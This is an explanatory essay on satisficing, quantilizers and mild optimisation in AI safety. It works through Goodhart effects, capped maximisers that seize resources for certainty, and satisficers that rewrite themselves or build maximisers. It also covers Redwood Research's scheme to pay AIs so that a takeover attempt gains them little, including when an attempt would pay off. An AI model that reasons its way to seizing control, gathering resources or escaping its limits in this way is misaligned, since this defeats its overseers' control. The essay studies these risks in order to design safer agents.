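# Satisficing over a prior: agents that sample good-enough plans instead of maximising reward

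## Sampling good-enough plans instead of the best one

An artificial agent usually chooses among plans by scoring them and taking the one with the highest score. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that the agent instead draw at random from the plans that reach a score set in advance as good enough.

An agent that trades shares to make money is usually designed to look for the plan that earns the most. A satisficing design starts with the plans a human trader might follow, keeps those that would earn at least a million dollars in a year, and picks one at random, so it will nearly always earn less than it could have.

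That loss is worth accepting because profit doesn't measure everything that matters. *New paper*, a 2015 announcement from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the same example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. If the agent has bet on falling prices, crashing the market may be its most profitable plan, and it would then crash the market deliberately if it always picked the top plan.

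Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans, and 100 of them earn at least a million dollars. Only the most profitable plan crashes the market. An agent that maximises profit will always choose that plan. An agent that picks at random from the 100 will choose it one time in a hundred, and one that picks at random from all 10,000 will choose it one time in 10,000. If the crash costs everyone else a billion dollars, picking from the 100 still does ten million dollars of damage on average, for a profit that may be little more than one million. Whether that is safe enough depends on how rare the bad plan was to begin with.

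### Terms

A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a policy that yields one, treated as a single choice. "Buy these shares in January and sell them in June" is a plan, and so is a rule for reacting to prices all year. The *proxy reward*, written U, is the score that the agent can compute and is meant to achieve, such as the trader's profit. Because a plan's outcome is uncertain, the agent usually works with expected profit, the average over the possible outcomes. A *hidden cost* is harm that a plan causes but the proxy reward does not count, such as the crash. *Over-optimisation* means raising the proxy reward so far that true value falls.

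The *prior*, or base distribution, written P, is the distribution over plans from which the agent draws before any selection by reward. It gives the probability that the agent would follow each plan if scores played no part. MIRI's example is a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. In statistics, a prior usually describes how probable someone thinks a hypothesis is before seeing the evidence, but P does not represent beliefs. An agent that knew everything about the stock market would still need P, and news about the market would change which plans look profitable without changing P.

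The *threshold*, τ, is the proxy reward that a plan must reach to count as acceptable, here a million dollars. The *pass rate*, q, is the prior probability that a plan reaches the threshold, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. A *threshold sampler* is an agent that draws from the prior restricted to plans that reach the threshold. A *quantilizer* does the same, but its designers fix the pass rate ("the top 1%"), which then determines the threshold. A *maximiser* takes the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

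These designs lie on one scale, set by q. When q is 100%, every plan passes and the agent samples from the prior. As q shrinks, fewer plans pass, until only the top one is left and the agent is a maximiser. MIRI therefore describes a quantilizer with a human prior as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

### Why the top-scoring plan is suspect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The MIRI survey *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) applies this to agents and distinguishes four ways it can happen. Two of them help explain why the top-ranked plan differs from the plans ranked slightly below it.

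One problem with choosing the highest-scoring plan is a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. Any score contains some error. A plan reaches the top of a long list partly by being good and partly by having a large error in its favour, so the winner tends to be more overrated than the rest. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a basketball team picked on height alone. Taller people tend to be better players, but anyone who expects that trend to hold as strongly for the chosen team will predictably be wrong.

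The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let a plan's true value be V, and let its score be U = V + e, where V and the error e are independent, bell-shaped and centred on zero, with variances σ²_V and σ²_e. The expected true value of a plan with score u is then

E[V | U = u] = u · σ²_V / (σ²_V + σ²_e).

If the plans' true values and the errors in their scores have equal variance, half of any score is error, on average. Among 10,000 such plans, with both variances equal to 1, the highest-scoring plan will score about 5.4 and be worth about 2.7. A plan drawn at random from the top 1% will score about 3.8 and be worth about 1.9.

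The maximiser's plan is worth much less than its score suggests, but it is still the better plan. With this kind of error, true value keeps rising with the score, so drawing at random from the top 1% only loses value. The optimizer's curse is a reason to distrust the top plan's score, but not by itself a reason to choose a different plan.

The case for sampling depends on the other mechanism, which Demski and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. The proxy tracks true value among ordinary plans but stops tracking it at the extremes. For example, more profit mostly reflects better judgement among the things traders normally do, but it may mostly reflect fraud or a crash among plans that earn a thousand times what a good trader earns. In that case true value falls as the score rises, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense. This is also hard to predict, because tests with weak selection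 stay within the range where the proxy works and find nothing wrong, and the change beyond that range can be sharp.

An agent can sometimes correct the errors in its scores and keep maximising. Demski and Garrabrant describe a case in which true values vary by about 1 and every score is off by 10, up or down with even odds. The plan with the highest score is then almost certain to be an overrated one. But someone who knows how the error behaves can undo it. A score of 12 must belong to a plan worth about 2, and a score of −7 to a plan worth about 3, so the second plan is better. This is Bayesian estimation, and it uses a prior in the usual sense, a belief about how values and errors are distributed.

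The calculation is often too large to carry out, and its result can be trusted only if the beliefs that go into it allow for the way the world is. Extremal Goodhart makes that second condition much harder to meet, because the top-ranked plans were selected for looking good according to those same beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any set of beliefs would be enough to catch the problems in proposals selected so strongly, and they doubt that human judgement would be either.

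The designers of a threshold sampler need not know the error in any particular plan, only have a distribution over plans whose error is small on average. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely fine, even though nobody has inspected a single apple. This comparison makes the method look somewhat safer than it is, because a threshold sampler draws only from the highest-scoring plans, and if the ruinous plans are the profitable ones, they will be among them. Had 30 of the trader's 100 passing plans been ruinous, the sampler would have followed a ruinous plan 30% of the time, although such plans made up only 0.3% of the prior.

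*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that some gap between the proxy and what people value is unavoidable. People cannot write down their intentions perfectly, and a model of limited size, trained on limited data with limited computing power, would miss even a perfectly written objective. The paper adds that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will make the proxy fail, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. It is about how hard developers optimise a system as a whole, but its reasoning also applies to how an agent picks a plan. The same uncertainty, however, means nobody can be sure that a given threshold for a good-enough plan is below the point where the proxy fails.

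### Satisficing before AI safety

The idea of stopping at good enough is much older than the worry about AI. In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* set out to replace the all-knowing chooser of economic theory with one that has limited information and limited power to calculate. Simon's chooser sets an aspiration level, above which an option is satisfactory, and takes the first option that exceeds it. Someone selling a house might set the level at $15,000. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are not. In two chess positions that Simon tried, looking for a good move instead of the best one cut the lines of play to examine from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100.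 Simon called this approach *satisficing* from 1956 onwards. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture, still explained satisficing models as a way to reach good enough decisions with a reasonable amount of computation.

In AI safety, the reason to stop searching early is distrust of the score, and this reason gets stronger as the search gets better. Saving computation is not a sufficient reason, because a powerful AI system might be able to run the full search, and an agent that stops only to save computation will search further as computing gets cheaper.

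The procedure does transfer, once a gap in it is filled. Simon remarked that there was no theory to predict the order in which a chess player examines moves, so when several moves are satisfactory, nobody can say which one the player will choose. For a human player this hardly matters. For a powerful agent it matters a great deal, because an efficient search might come to the market crash first, and the crash passes the test. Suppose instead that the order is random: the agent draws a plan from the prior, keeps it if it passes, and otherwise draws again. Each draw passes with probability q. The chance of ending up with some particular passing plan *a* is the chance of drawing it first, plus the chance of failing once and then drawing it, and so on:

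P(*a*) + (1 − q)P(*a*) + (1 − q)²P(*a*) + … = P(*a*)/q.

This distribution is the prior P restricted to the plans that pass, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Drawing plans from P until one passes produces the same distribution, so a threshold sampler is Simon's chooser with a fixed aspiration level and a search order drawn from P. It needs 1/q draws on average, where q is the probability that a plan drawn from P passes. For the trader, that is 100 draws.

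### From a warning to the quantilizer

Satisficing entered the discussion of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, largely as something that would not work. On 21 October 2011 Stuart Armstrong, of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Satisficers want to become maximisers* on the forum LessWrong. He warned that an agent content with a set level of expected reward could reach that level by rewriting itself as a maximiser. LessWrong's *Satisficer* page, an index of posts on the subject, lists three more by Armstrong between 5 and 11 March 2015, two of them attempts to define or build a satisficer. Later that year Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantilizer in a paper for a workshop at AAAI-16, a large AI conference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI,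 wrote about the wider aim, which he called mild optimisation, on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an agent that, when someone asks for one pink car, paints one car pink and stops. The page discusses Taylor's design, so the current version is no older than the quantilizer. Its main argument for the design is that a quantilizer is less ready than a satisficer to turn itself into a maximiser.

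### Threshold, prior and randomness

Taylor's design has three working parts, and it helps to see what happens to the trader when each one is missing.

Without the threshold, the agent follows a random human trading plan, so it crashes the market no more often than human traders do and earns no more than they do. The threshold makes the agent useful, but it also multiplies the risk of a crash by a hundred. How do usefulness and harm change as the threshold rises, and is there a level at which the added usefulness justifies the added risk?

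The prior determines what share of the passing plans are dangerous. A prior based on human trading habits gives little weight to plans that crash the market. A prior that gave equal weight to every possible sequence of orders would lack this information, and the plans that passed might look like nothing a trader has ever done. What must the prior contain for a random passing plan to be safe, and where could anyone get such a prior?

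An agent free to choose any passing plan might choose the crash every time. Drawing lots prevents that, but still selects the crash one time in a hundred. A fixed rule, such as choosing the passing plan with the fewest trades, might avoid the crash altogether. This raises the question of what randomness does that a good rule could not.

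## Why a capped reward or a satisficing rule is not enough

A threshold sampler needs a prior, and good priors are hard to find. Two simpler designs don't need one. The trader's designers could cap its reward at a million dollars of profit, so that it gains nothing by earning more. Or they could let it follow any plan whose expected profit is at least a million. People call both designs satisficing, and a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer* points out that the word, unlike "expected utility maximiser", has no standard definition. The two designs behave differently and fail for different reasons.

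### Capping the reward or capping its average

A *capped maximiser* counts the reward of each outcome only up to a cap, c, and takes the plan with the highest average of these capped rewards, E[min(U, c)]. A satisficer averages the full reward and accepts a plan if that average reaches a target, t (E[U] ≥ t).

A comment under Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* uses a gamble to show how a satisficer differs from a maximiser with a capped reward. A plan has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise produces none. On average it makes ten paperclips, so a satisficer with a target of nine can accept it, even though the plan will almost certainly produce nothing. A maximiser with a cap of nine counts only nine of the 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, so it values the gamble at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and far prefers nine certain paperclips.

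| Plan | E[U] | Passes a target of 9? | E[min(U, 9)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine paperclips for certain | 9 | yes | 9 |
| Ten paperclips with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 9 | yes | 8.1 |
| Eight paperclips for certain | 8 | no | 8 |
| 10¹⁰¹ paperclips with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, otherwise none | 10 | yes | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The satisficer turns down a guaranteed eight paperclips and accepts the gamble, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by settling for enough. A threshold sampler that scores plans by expected reward applies the same test, so the gamble would pass its threshold too, and only the prior makes the sampler unlikely to pick it.

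### A capped reward and the pursuit of certainty

The capped maximiser handles the gamble sensibly, but it is still a maximiser. Yudkowsky's example on Arbital is a request to paint one car pink. The reward is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. The expected reward is the probability that at least one car is pink. A plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 therefore ranks above one with probability 0.999, and the agent will choose it however many more resources it uses, because the reward doesn't depend on resource use.

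Suppose each paint job fails one time in a thousand, independently of the others. The probability that at least one paint job succeeds is 0.999 with one car, 0.999999 with two, and 1 − 10⁻³ⁿ with n. Each extra car raises this probability by about a thousandth as much as the previous one did, but always raises it. More generally, Yudkowsky states that if for every plan there is a slightly better one that takes one more erg of energy (a tiny amount), the agent will use up all the energy it can reach.

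Real failures are rarely independent. If the agent has misidentified what a car is, painting a thousand more won't help, and it would do better to spend its resources on checking. Nick Bostrom makes roughly this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes the relevant passage, about an AI that only has to make a million paperclips. The AI has only uncertain evidence from its senses that it has made them, so if it reasons sensibly, it never puts the chance of having failed at exactly zero. It keeps making paperclips to shrink that chance, and it might build an enormous computer to look for some obscure way it could have miscounted. Danaher notes that asking for a range, say 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips, has the same problem.

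How far an agent goes in pursuit of certainty depends on what else it can lose. Taking over a paint factory might get it switched off before any car is pink, and a weak agent could well maximise its chances by painting one car carefully and stopping. A deadline of noon would also limit the agent, since nothing it does later can raise the probability of success, but it would still have every reason to use whatever it can get before then. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's reading-group post on this part of Bostrom's book, similarly says that short time horizons and goals that need few resources make it less worthwhile to build infrastructure. So the pursuit of certainty is mainly a worry about agents for which extra resources are easy to get and safe to take. Danaher was unsure how much weight to give such remote-sounding possibilities.

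The obvious repair is to penalise resource use. If the score drops by 0.00001 for each car painted, the agent in the example stops at two, since the third car would raise the probability of success by only about 0.000001. One commenter on Grace's post went further, proposing to ask for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world", and argued that an AI able to understand "make ten paperclips" could understand the rest as well. It probably could, but the agent acts on its score, so somebody has to put "disturbing the world" into the score, and the agent will minimise whatever they wrote down. Yudkowsky warns that an agent with a low-impact penalty would push the measured impact as close to zero as possible, down to the twentieth decimal place, and that this could break a measure with even a subtle flaw.

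### Paying an AI so that it has little to gain

Developers may end up with something like a capped maximiser even if they don't want one, because training could produce an AI that wants a high score on each task, and scores have a maximum. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in 2026, proposes that developers give such an AI the top score after every task unless they have caught it undermining their control. If the AI wants a training update based on a perfect score, they can compute the update without deploying the result, so the model in use doesn't change. They would add a small bonus for good work so that the AI keeps trying.

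The size of the payment comes from a choice between two offers. Call the outcome in which the developers catch the AI and pay it nothing 0, and the best thing they could cheaply give it 1. They look for a payment that the AI finds about as good as a 99% chance of getting 1. If the AI thinks the developers will keep their promise with probability d, cooperating is worth 0.99d. Trying to seize control is worth about p, the chance that the attempt succeeds. An AI with only cheap preferences therefore gains from a takeover only when

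p > 0.99d.

At d = 0.95, the attempt has to be about 94% likely to succeed for the AI to gain from it. Without the payment, an AI that expected only 0.2 from cooperating would gain from an attempt with a 21% chance of success. The payment raises the threshold this much at almost no cost to the developers.

However, the inequality has the same problem as the pink car example. The paid AI still ranks 0.999 above 0.94, and it would take over if it could do so with near certainty. Redwood Research accepts this and says that the method does not scale indefinitely, since vastly more powerful AIs would still be likely to take control. But the payment scheme is meant for agents that can't yet secure more certainty at little risk, and it could work for them even if Bostrom is right about agents that can.

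Just as Bostrom's AI cannot be sure it made the paperclips, an AI on this scheme cannot be sure it was paid, because its developers control most of what it sees and could have planted its memories of past payments. If d falls to 0.5, an attempt with even odds of success becomes worthwhile. An overconfident AI is similarly dangerous because it acts on its own estimate of p.

The AI's wants also have to be easy to satisfy. A high score on the current task is easy to grant, but influence over the models that a company deploys is not. If easy wants make up 90% of what drives an AI and ambitious ones the other 10%, then once the easy wants are satisfied, the ambitious ones will drive its behaviour, restrained mainly by its fear of losing what satisfies the easy ones.

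There is little evidence yet on whether developers can find out what an AI wants. The post describes only two trials of a version of the procedure, both on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one trial, the sure offer was by mistake at least as good as the gamble, so choosing it would have revealed nothing.

Redwood Research's contributors disagreed most about whether an AI in this position would still work hard. Training could restore its effort, but might do so by making the AI care more about the bonus and less about the guaranteed payment, and it would then no longer be content with what it gets.

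### A satisficing rule leaves the choice open

A satisficer doesn't need to be as certain as possible of success. If its target is a 0.95 chance of a pink car, it can paint one car and succeed with probability 0.999. Yudkowsky agrees that such a rule permits mild plans, but objects that it also permits a plan that turns every reachable planet into pink cars and succeeds with probability 0.99999999. Bostrom makes much the same objection to a 95% probability target for making paperclips, since nothing guarantees that the AI will reach 95% in a way a human would think of.

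In a short post on 5 March 2015, Armstrong argued that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined, which he thought was a more basic problem than any tendency to become a maximiser. His example is an agent with a target of 0.5 and one minute in which it can press a button that makes a paperclip, which is enough to meet the target. The agent could just press the button, or it could first turn itself into a maximiser, write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, or send out a subagent to convert the universe into cream cheese. The satisficing rule allows all of these.

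Armstrong followed it six days later with *Defining a limited satisficer*, which starts from the agent people tend to imagine, one that makes the least effort needed and leaves the rest of the world alone. He argued that designers who want those features have to specify them. The features he listed include giving no effective help to a maximiser of the same reward and putting up no effective resistance to an agent trying to drive that reward down. A commenter objected that a satisficer would resist such an agent as hard as it could once the reward was in danger of dropping below the target. Armstrong answered that he wanted to avoid exactly this behaviour, and that he was following the intuitive idea of satisficing, not the formal definition.

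Simon had left the order of search open, and another commenter proposed that a well-behaved satisficer would consider plans roughly in order of effort and side effects. To keep a room at the right brightness, it would consider adjusting the curtains early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get to it. This ordering needs a measure of side effects, with all the difficulties of an impact penalty, though the agent doesn't have to minimise the measure if the ordering is only approximate. A threshold sampler instead draws the order at random from a prior, which replaces the measure with a distribution.

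A satisficer with no special ordering may not usually settle on something harmless. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) lists satisficing and quantilizing among the decision rules that generally choose from larger sets of options more often than from smaller ones. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or gather resources, which keeps three other outcomes within reach. If exactly one of the four outcomes is good enough, and each is equally likely to be that one, the agent has to gather resources three times out of four.

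If all four outcomes are good enough, an agent that picks among them uniformly still gathers resources three times out of four. A prior with 97% of its weight on shutting down would lower the chance to 3%. Sampling by itself doesn't make an agent mild, because an agent that samples from a uniform prior can be as likely to gather resources as the satisficer.

### The argument that satisficers become maximisers

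A satisficing rule allows an agent to stop being a satisficer. Armstrong argued in 2011 that an agent able to rewrite its own code can expect at least as much reward from becoming a maximiser as from remaining a satisficer, unless other agents specifically punish maximisers. This is because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected reward, whereas a satisficer sometimes makes a different one.

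A satisficer with a strategy that meets its target could also meet the target by rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the maximiser to carry out the strategy. Armstrong says the rewrite is the easier option if it is simple and the strategy is complicated. He concludes that unless designers can write exceedingly good rules against such rewrites, they should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

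Most of this shows only that becoming a maximiser is an *acceptable* plan. The claim that satisficers *want* to become maximisers depends on the remark about ease, but ease is not part of the satisficing rule. Ease would matter to an agent whose search reaches simple plans first. Many searches do work like that, so the worry is fair, but it depends on how the designers built the search.

One commenter asked why an agent that was already doing well enough would change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would be enough to meet the agent's target, while remaining a satisficer might not be. An agent that could always meet its target by staying as it was would never get anything done.

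Another person offered a choice between 20 certain paperclips and a 90% chance of an astronomically large number, and thought a satisficer would definitely take the 20. On Armstrong's definition both options are good enough, so the agent is indifferent between them. The obvious way to break the tie is to prefer the option that keeps the agent satisfied later on. Armstrong had tried to design an agent like that and couldn't get it to work. If the agent must never let its expected reward fall below the target again, it can reach the target once and then blind itself or switch itself off, since an agent that learns nothing new never has to lower its estimate.

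Another suggestion was to give the agent several rewards, each with a target, because maximising one could ruin its chance of getting enough of another. Armstrong thought this reduced to the case of a single reward. For two rewards U₁ and U₂ with targets N₁ and N₂, the agent can combine them as U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂) and require E[U₃] > 0.

The reduction isn't exact, for the same reason that a capped maximiser differs from a satisficer. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two rewards beats its target by 3 and which misses by 1. Each reward beats its target by 1 on average, so both requirements hold, but U₃ is −1 either way. The combined rule is therefore stricter than the two separate ones. Armstrong's broader point still holds, because an agent with several targets has no rule for choosing among the plans that meet them all. The commenter's best reply was that people care about hundreds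 or thousands of things, and a plan can't easily provide enough of most of them while neglecting the rest. That is plausible, but the safety then comes mostly from a better proxy, not from satisficing.

The most persistent critic said the argument was circular. Armstrong had given the agent a maximiser's reward and added a separate satisficing rule, so the agent would remove the rule if it could. The critic compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible but lives under laws that he can switch off. If satisficing were part of the utility function, the critic argued, the agent would no longer want to become a maximiser. Armstrong answered that this described a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that satisficers under either definition are maximisers or soon become them.

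They may have settled too quickly. The critic's formula gave a utility of 9 whenever *expected* paperclips reached nine, so it capped the average, which is the satisficing rule in different notation. As the critic said, an agent that follows this rule is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximiser, but that indifference does not prevent it from becoming one.

### The game show

A commenter, BruceyB, found a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally the Satisficer has a target of nine paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten.

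Sally knows that if she wins the toss she will accept the nine, because nine meets her target. As a satisficer she can therefore expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.

A maximiser would turn down the nine and take the ten, and can expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Only the second figure reaches her target, so she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss. In this example she has to rewrite herself to reach the target, whatever the order of her search. Armstrong added a mention of the example to his post.

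A critic replied that the example switched between two meanings of satisficer, and a capped maximiser does behave differently here. With a cap of nine, the ten paperclips count as nine, so both ways of playing are worth 8.5 and Sally has no reason to change. The example also depends on Sally's target being nine, the highest average that any way of playing can achieve. The rewrite is necessary only when the target is above 8.5, where ordinary satisficing falls short.

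Sally's trouble comes from deciding one move at a time. If she could commit to a complete policy before the toss, she would choose "turn down the nine" and leave her code alone. An agent that uses updateless decision theory already does this, since it picks the best policy in advance. Armstrong inferred that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser, and that one with limited foresight might rewrite itself as a precaution, in case it couldn't work out all the right policies beforehand. Another commenter pointed out that the agent would stay closer to a satisficer than Armstrong suggested, because it would still break ties in its original way when several policies met the target. A threshold sampler that draws whole policies can also draw "turn down the nine", and it can carry that policy out without becoming a maximiser.

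### Approving of a successor

Yudkowsky calls an agent that can redesign itself *reflectively consistent* if it will approve of building another agent that decides the way it does. Arbital's *Reflective stability* defines a stronger property: an agent is *reflectively stable* in some respect if it will only build successors that think as it does in that respect. An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in its goal, because it would only build other paperclip maximisers. A satisficer is consistent, because another satisficer will usually meet its target. But it isn't stable, because a maximiser will meet the target too, so the satisficer could build one instead.

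Armstrong went further in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, a 2017 post that also introduces a "doubly bounded satisficer" meant to avoid turning directly into a maximiser. He wrote that satisficers aren't even reflectively consistent, because they sometimes prefer to become maximisers. Sally is an example. The two statements are compatible if consistency depends on the situation. A satisficer approves of a satisficing successor whenever that successor would reach the target, but on the game show the successor wouldn't reach it.

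Requiring a successor only to be good enough has some advantages. Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem of *Vingean reflection*, which is how an agent can trust its future self to pursue its goals without predicting exactly what that self will do, much as a driver plans a route but not every turn of the wheel. They report that the results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers. The weaker requirement probably helps, since showing that a successor will do well enough should be easier than showing that it will do as well as possible. But a maximiser would also meet this requirement.

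Forbidding the agent to edit its own code wouldn't solve this, because the agent could build a maximiser somewhere else. One commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post thought this was the real danger, because an effective way to get enough of something is often to create a helper that gathers as much as it can, and the helper may carry on after the satisficer has enough. The helper doesn't have to be a maximiser. Another commenter mentioned a self-replicating paperclip factory, which would be extremely dangerous even if it didn't optimise anything very cleverly.

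It is also hard to say what counts as building an optimiser. Yudkowsky points out that even a thermostat forces one part of the world to a particular temperature. The agent's own thinking also includes many steps where taking the highest-ranked option would be as easy as taking a random good one. In his view, we can rely on a seemingly mild satisficer to stay mild only if it never sets up anything more complicated than a pocket calculator.

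### How likely a sampler is to build a maximiser

Like a satisficer, a threshold sampler accepts a plan that creates a maximiser if the plan reaches the threshold, but it limits the chance of choosing one. Let m be the prior's total weight on plans that turn the agent into a maximiser or build one. Sampling multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 1/q, so the agent chooses one of these plans with probability at most m/q. If one in a million of the trader's prior plans involves a maximiser, and 1% of all plans pass, the chance is at most one in 10,000. A satisficer has no such limit and could choose one of these plans with any probability up to 1.

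The protection depends on m being much smaller than q, and a designer who fixes the threshold can remove it by setting the threshold too high. If the trader has to earn so much that only plans involving a maximiser succeed, the pass rate falls and the sampler picks one of those plans every time. Sally's target had the same effect. A quantilizer avoids this by fixing the pass rate instead. If 1% of the prior always passes, plans with a millionth of the prior's weight are picked at most once in 10,000 samples on average.

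But nobody knows how small m is, and a prior based on human behaviour may not make it small. Human traders run portfolio-optimisation software every day. That is harmless enough, but it makes "build something that optimises" an ordinary human plan, and the dangerous versions differ mainly in how powerful the result is. Yudkowsky remarks that a sufficiently advanced human intelligence would at some point get lazy and start building an artificial general intelligence, because that is easier than doing the work. For a hard enough task, such plans could make up a large share of those that pass.

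Demski and Garrabrant observe that a quantilizing agent also has no special reason to keep the quantilization algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents. Its plans could include a successor that samples more aggressively, for example from the top 1% of the plans in its own top 1%. That successor would sample from the top 0.01% of plans, so it could multiply the probability of a dangerous plan by up to 10,000, compared with 100 for the original. Such a change is unlikely in any one draw because it has low prior weight. But the original agent has no preference against it, and a successor that is a full maximiser would have strong reason to stay one.

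## Drawing from a prior above a threshold, and the bound on harm

Sampling limits an agent's chance of building a maximiser because it multiplies the prior probability of any plan by at most 1/q. The same factor limits the average harm from every other kind of bad plan, including kinds nobody has thought of. The proof is short and requires an exact definition of the agent.

### The sampler and the quantilizer

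Write P(a) for the prior probability of plan *a* and U(a) for its expected proxy reward. The threshold sampler follows plan *a* with probability

P(a | U(a) ≥ τ) = P(a)/q if U(a) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The score determines only whether a plan passes the threshold. If human traders follow one passing plan ten times as often as another, the sampler also picks it ten times as often, even if the rarer plan earns far more.

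Suppose the trader has just three plans, with rewards and hidden costs in the same units.

| Plan | Prior probability | Proxy reward U | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trading | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Skilful trading | 0.0999 | 5 | 0 |
| Crashing the market | 0.0001 | 100 | 1,000 |

An agent that samples from the prior has an expected hidden cost of 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1. With a threshold of 5, skilful trading and the crash both pass, so q = 0.1. The sampler trades skilfully with probability 0.0999/0.1 = 0.999 and crashes the market with probability 0.001. Its expected reward is about 5.1, up from 1.4 under the prior, and its expected hidden cost is 1.0. With a threshold of 6, only the crash passes, so the sampler always crashes the market, as a maximiser would, at a hidden cost of 1,000.

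Taylor's quantilizer starts from q instead. It ranks the plans by U, works down from the top until it has collected a share q of the prior's probability, and then draws a plan from those it has collected. Her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, appeared in AAAI's 2016 workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society. She had already published much of the mathematics in a post on 28 September 2015, *Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint*.

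Usually the last step down collects too much. If q = 0.01 in the trading example, the crash supplies only 0.0001 of the probability, but adding skilful trading brings the total to 0.1. The quantilizer therefore takes only part of the probability at the threshold. Let G be the prior probability of scoring strictly above τ, and T the probability of scoring exactly τ. The quantilizer follows plan *a* with probability

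- P(a)/q if U(a) > τ,
- (P(a)/T) × (1 − G/q) if U(a) = τ,
- 0 if U(a) < τ.

So at q = 0.01 the crash gets 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, and skilful trading gets the remaining 0.99.

If several plans tie at the threshold, this rule divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their prior probabilities. Taylor's post splits ties this way, and so does the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, allows tied plans to go in any order. Suppose skilful trading stands for 999 separate tied plans, each with a prior probability of 0.0001. The proportional rule makes each of them about 9.9 times as likely as it was under the prior. With an arbitrary order, the first 99 become 100 times as likely and the other 900 are never chosen. Both versions stay within the limit of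 1/q = 100, but an arbitrary order could give all of this probability to the worst plans if they were put first.

### The bound on expected harm

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of plan *a*, which may be zero but never negative. Write E_P[c] for the average hidden cost under the prior and E_A[c] for the average under the agent. For a threshold sampler,

E_A[c] = Σ P(a)c(a)/q, summed over the passing plans,

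≤ Σ P(a)c(a)/q, summed over all plans,

= E_P[c]/q.

The inequality holds because the second sum includes the failing plans as well, and adding costs that are zero or more cannot make a sum smaller. (If hidden gains could offset hidden costs, the extra terms might be negative and the step would fail.) The proof also works for a quantilizer with ties. The plans at or above the threshold have a combined prior probability of at least q, so G + T ≥ q, and a tied plan's density ratio is

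(1 − G/q)/T = (q − G)/(qT) ≤ 1/q.

Every plan therefore has a density ratio of at most 1/q, so the expected harm can grow by at most that factor. In MIRI's summary, an agent that picks from the top 10% of plans does at most 10 times as much expected harm as one that samples from the prior, and an agent that picks from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

If c is 1 for disastrous plans and 0 for the rest, the bound limits the probability of choosing any disastrous plan, just as the earlier limit did for plans that build a maximiser. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that must reduce cancer rates and could do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. A sampler will seldom choose such a plan if the prior makes it rare enough.

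The proof doesn't depend on where U came from or how accurate it is. The designers don't have to know c either, because the bound holds for every possible hidden cost. Even if the agent became much better at predicting profits, the bound would not loosen as long as q and P stayed the same. Better predictions change which plans pass, which could raise the expected harm as far as the bound but not beyond it.

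However, the bound is only relative to the average harm under the prior. If ordinary human trading causes an average of a million dollars of hidden damage, a sampler with q = 0.01 may cause an average of as much as a hundred million.

In many cases the sampler will do much better than the bound. If harm is unrelated to profit, the expected cost stays at the prior's level. If harm comes mainly from incompetence, selecting for profit reduces it. For example, if ordinary trading had a hidden cost of 1/9 and the crash had none, the prior's expected cost would still be 0.1, but the sampler's would be zero at τ = 5. The trading example reaches the bound because all the harm is in a plan that passes. That case is the worrying one, since a plan can be very profitable because it harms others.

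### Measuring the departure from the prior

An earlier post that led to Taylor's, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, used the same bound for a machine that makes burritos. The machine is a nanofactory, which builds things atom by atom. It has learned a distribution over burritos from examples, but it can print only some of them, so it samples from the printable ones. The post measures how far the result departs from the learned distribution in "bits of unnaturalness",

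log₂ of the largest density ratio, max A(a)/P(a),

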